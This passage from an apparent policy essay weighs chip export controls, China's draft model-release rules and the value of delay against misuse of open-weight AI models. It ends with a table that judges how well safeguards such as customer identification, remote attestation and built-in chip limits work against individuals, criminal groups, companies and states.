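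Chips remain a possible chokepoint because people cannot copy them. Controls like the November rule, which covers foreign factories, rental and diversion, can restrict the training of K3's successors and how many copies of a model a restricted company runs. However, they barely affect someone who needs 16 chips.

A government can also act before a model is published, as China's draft export controls do for its own developers. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no earlier revision of the catalogue came with an interim registration system, which Beijing is using to collect data that will help it decide what to license. If the final rules stopped a dangerous model from becoming public, they would do more against individuals and criminals than any later control on chips. That is unlikely, because the draft makes licences for open release nearly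 automatic.

### The value of delay and added cost

Critics argue that chip controls only postpone the problem. An article in Lawfare calls it a "fallacy" to believe that denying AI capabilities to rivals keeps the United States ahead. On this view, rivals will catch up anyway, and American policy will have relied on a temporary advantage.

The opposing view is that a temporary advantage is still useful. 80,000 Hours argues that China has kept up only with American help, including American chips. Losing its rented chips might delay Moonshot by six months or more. If every open-weight developer faced the same delay, the present gap of six to eight months could roughly double. Software companies could use that time to find and fix weaknesses in their software, using the best closed models, before attackers could run an equivalent privately.

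A delay helps only if defenders use the time to prepare, which small hospitals and local governments may be unable to do. It must also affect every developer near the frontier, because attackers need only one capable model. Delaying Kimi K4 would achieve little if DeepSeek, Zhipu or an American company published a similar model on schedule.

The value of making misuse harder depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model for fraud, and 900 of them give up because of safeguards. The other 100 may be the most skilled, but there would probably still be much less fraud. If ten groups want to start a pandemic and safeguards stop nine, the tenth could still cause a catastrophe. Making misuse harder is therefore a reasonable aim for common crimes. For the rarest and worst harms, it can only be one precaution among several, and governments also need defences that work whatever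 model an attacker has.

Stricter controls may also drive ordinary users away from supervised services. The case for delay is strongest where the burden falls on a few very large customers, and weakest where a rule would have to cover every small rental to catch a handful of criminals.

### Actors and safeguards compared

The table gives a judgement of each safeguard's main effect if governments required it and companies applied it competently. "Stops" means most attempts would fail, "slows" means they would take more time or money, "detects" means someone would probably find out, and "misses" means the safeguard would make little difference. The column for states assumes no inspection treaty.

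| Safeguard | Lone individual | Criminal group | Company avoiding rules | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Misses: small rentals attract little attention | Slows: the group needs a front company or stolen identity | Detects: billing and ownership records reveal large rentals | Slows: it needs intermediaries abroad, but not at home |
| Workload classification | Misses: the job is too small or runs at home | Misses: criminal and ordinary prompts produce similar power use | Detects: a large training run is hard to disguise | Misses: it controls the records in its own data centres |
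| Model certification and prompt filters at hosting services | Slows: a determined person must run a model privately | Slows: a private copy costs more than a hosted one | Stops: mainstream services refuse to offer an uncertified model | Misses: it can run its own copy |
| Location verification | Misses: home computers are not covered | Misses: rented chips are where they should be | Detects: diverted chips stop answering or answer from the wrong place | Detects: missing chips suggest smuggling, but domestic chips never report |
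| Remote attestation | Misses: nobody asks a home computer for a report | Misses: an ordinary rented server need not prove what it runs | Detects: a regulator can require proof of the model and filter | Misses: it can refuse to provide reports |
| Limits built into new chips | Misses: personal and older hardware has no such limits | Misses: one or two servers would probably be exempt | Stops: an unlicensed frontier run cannot continue on new chips | Slows: it must defeat many chips or use older and domestic ones |
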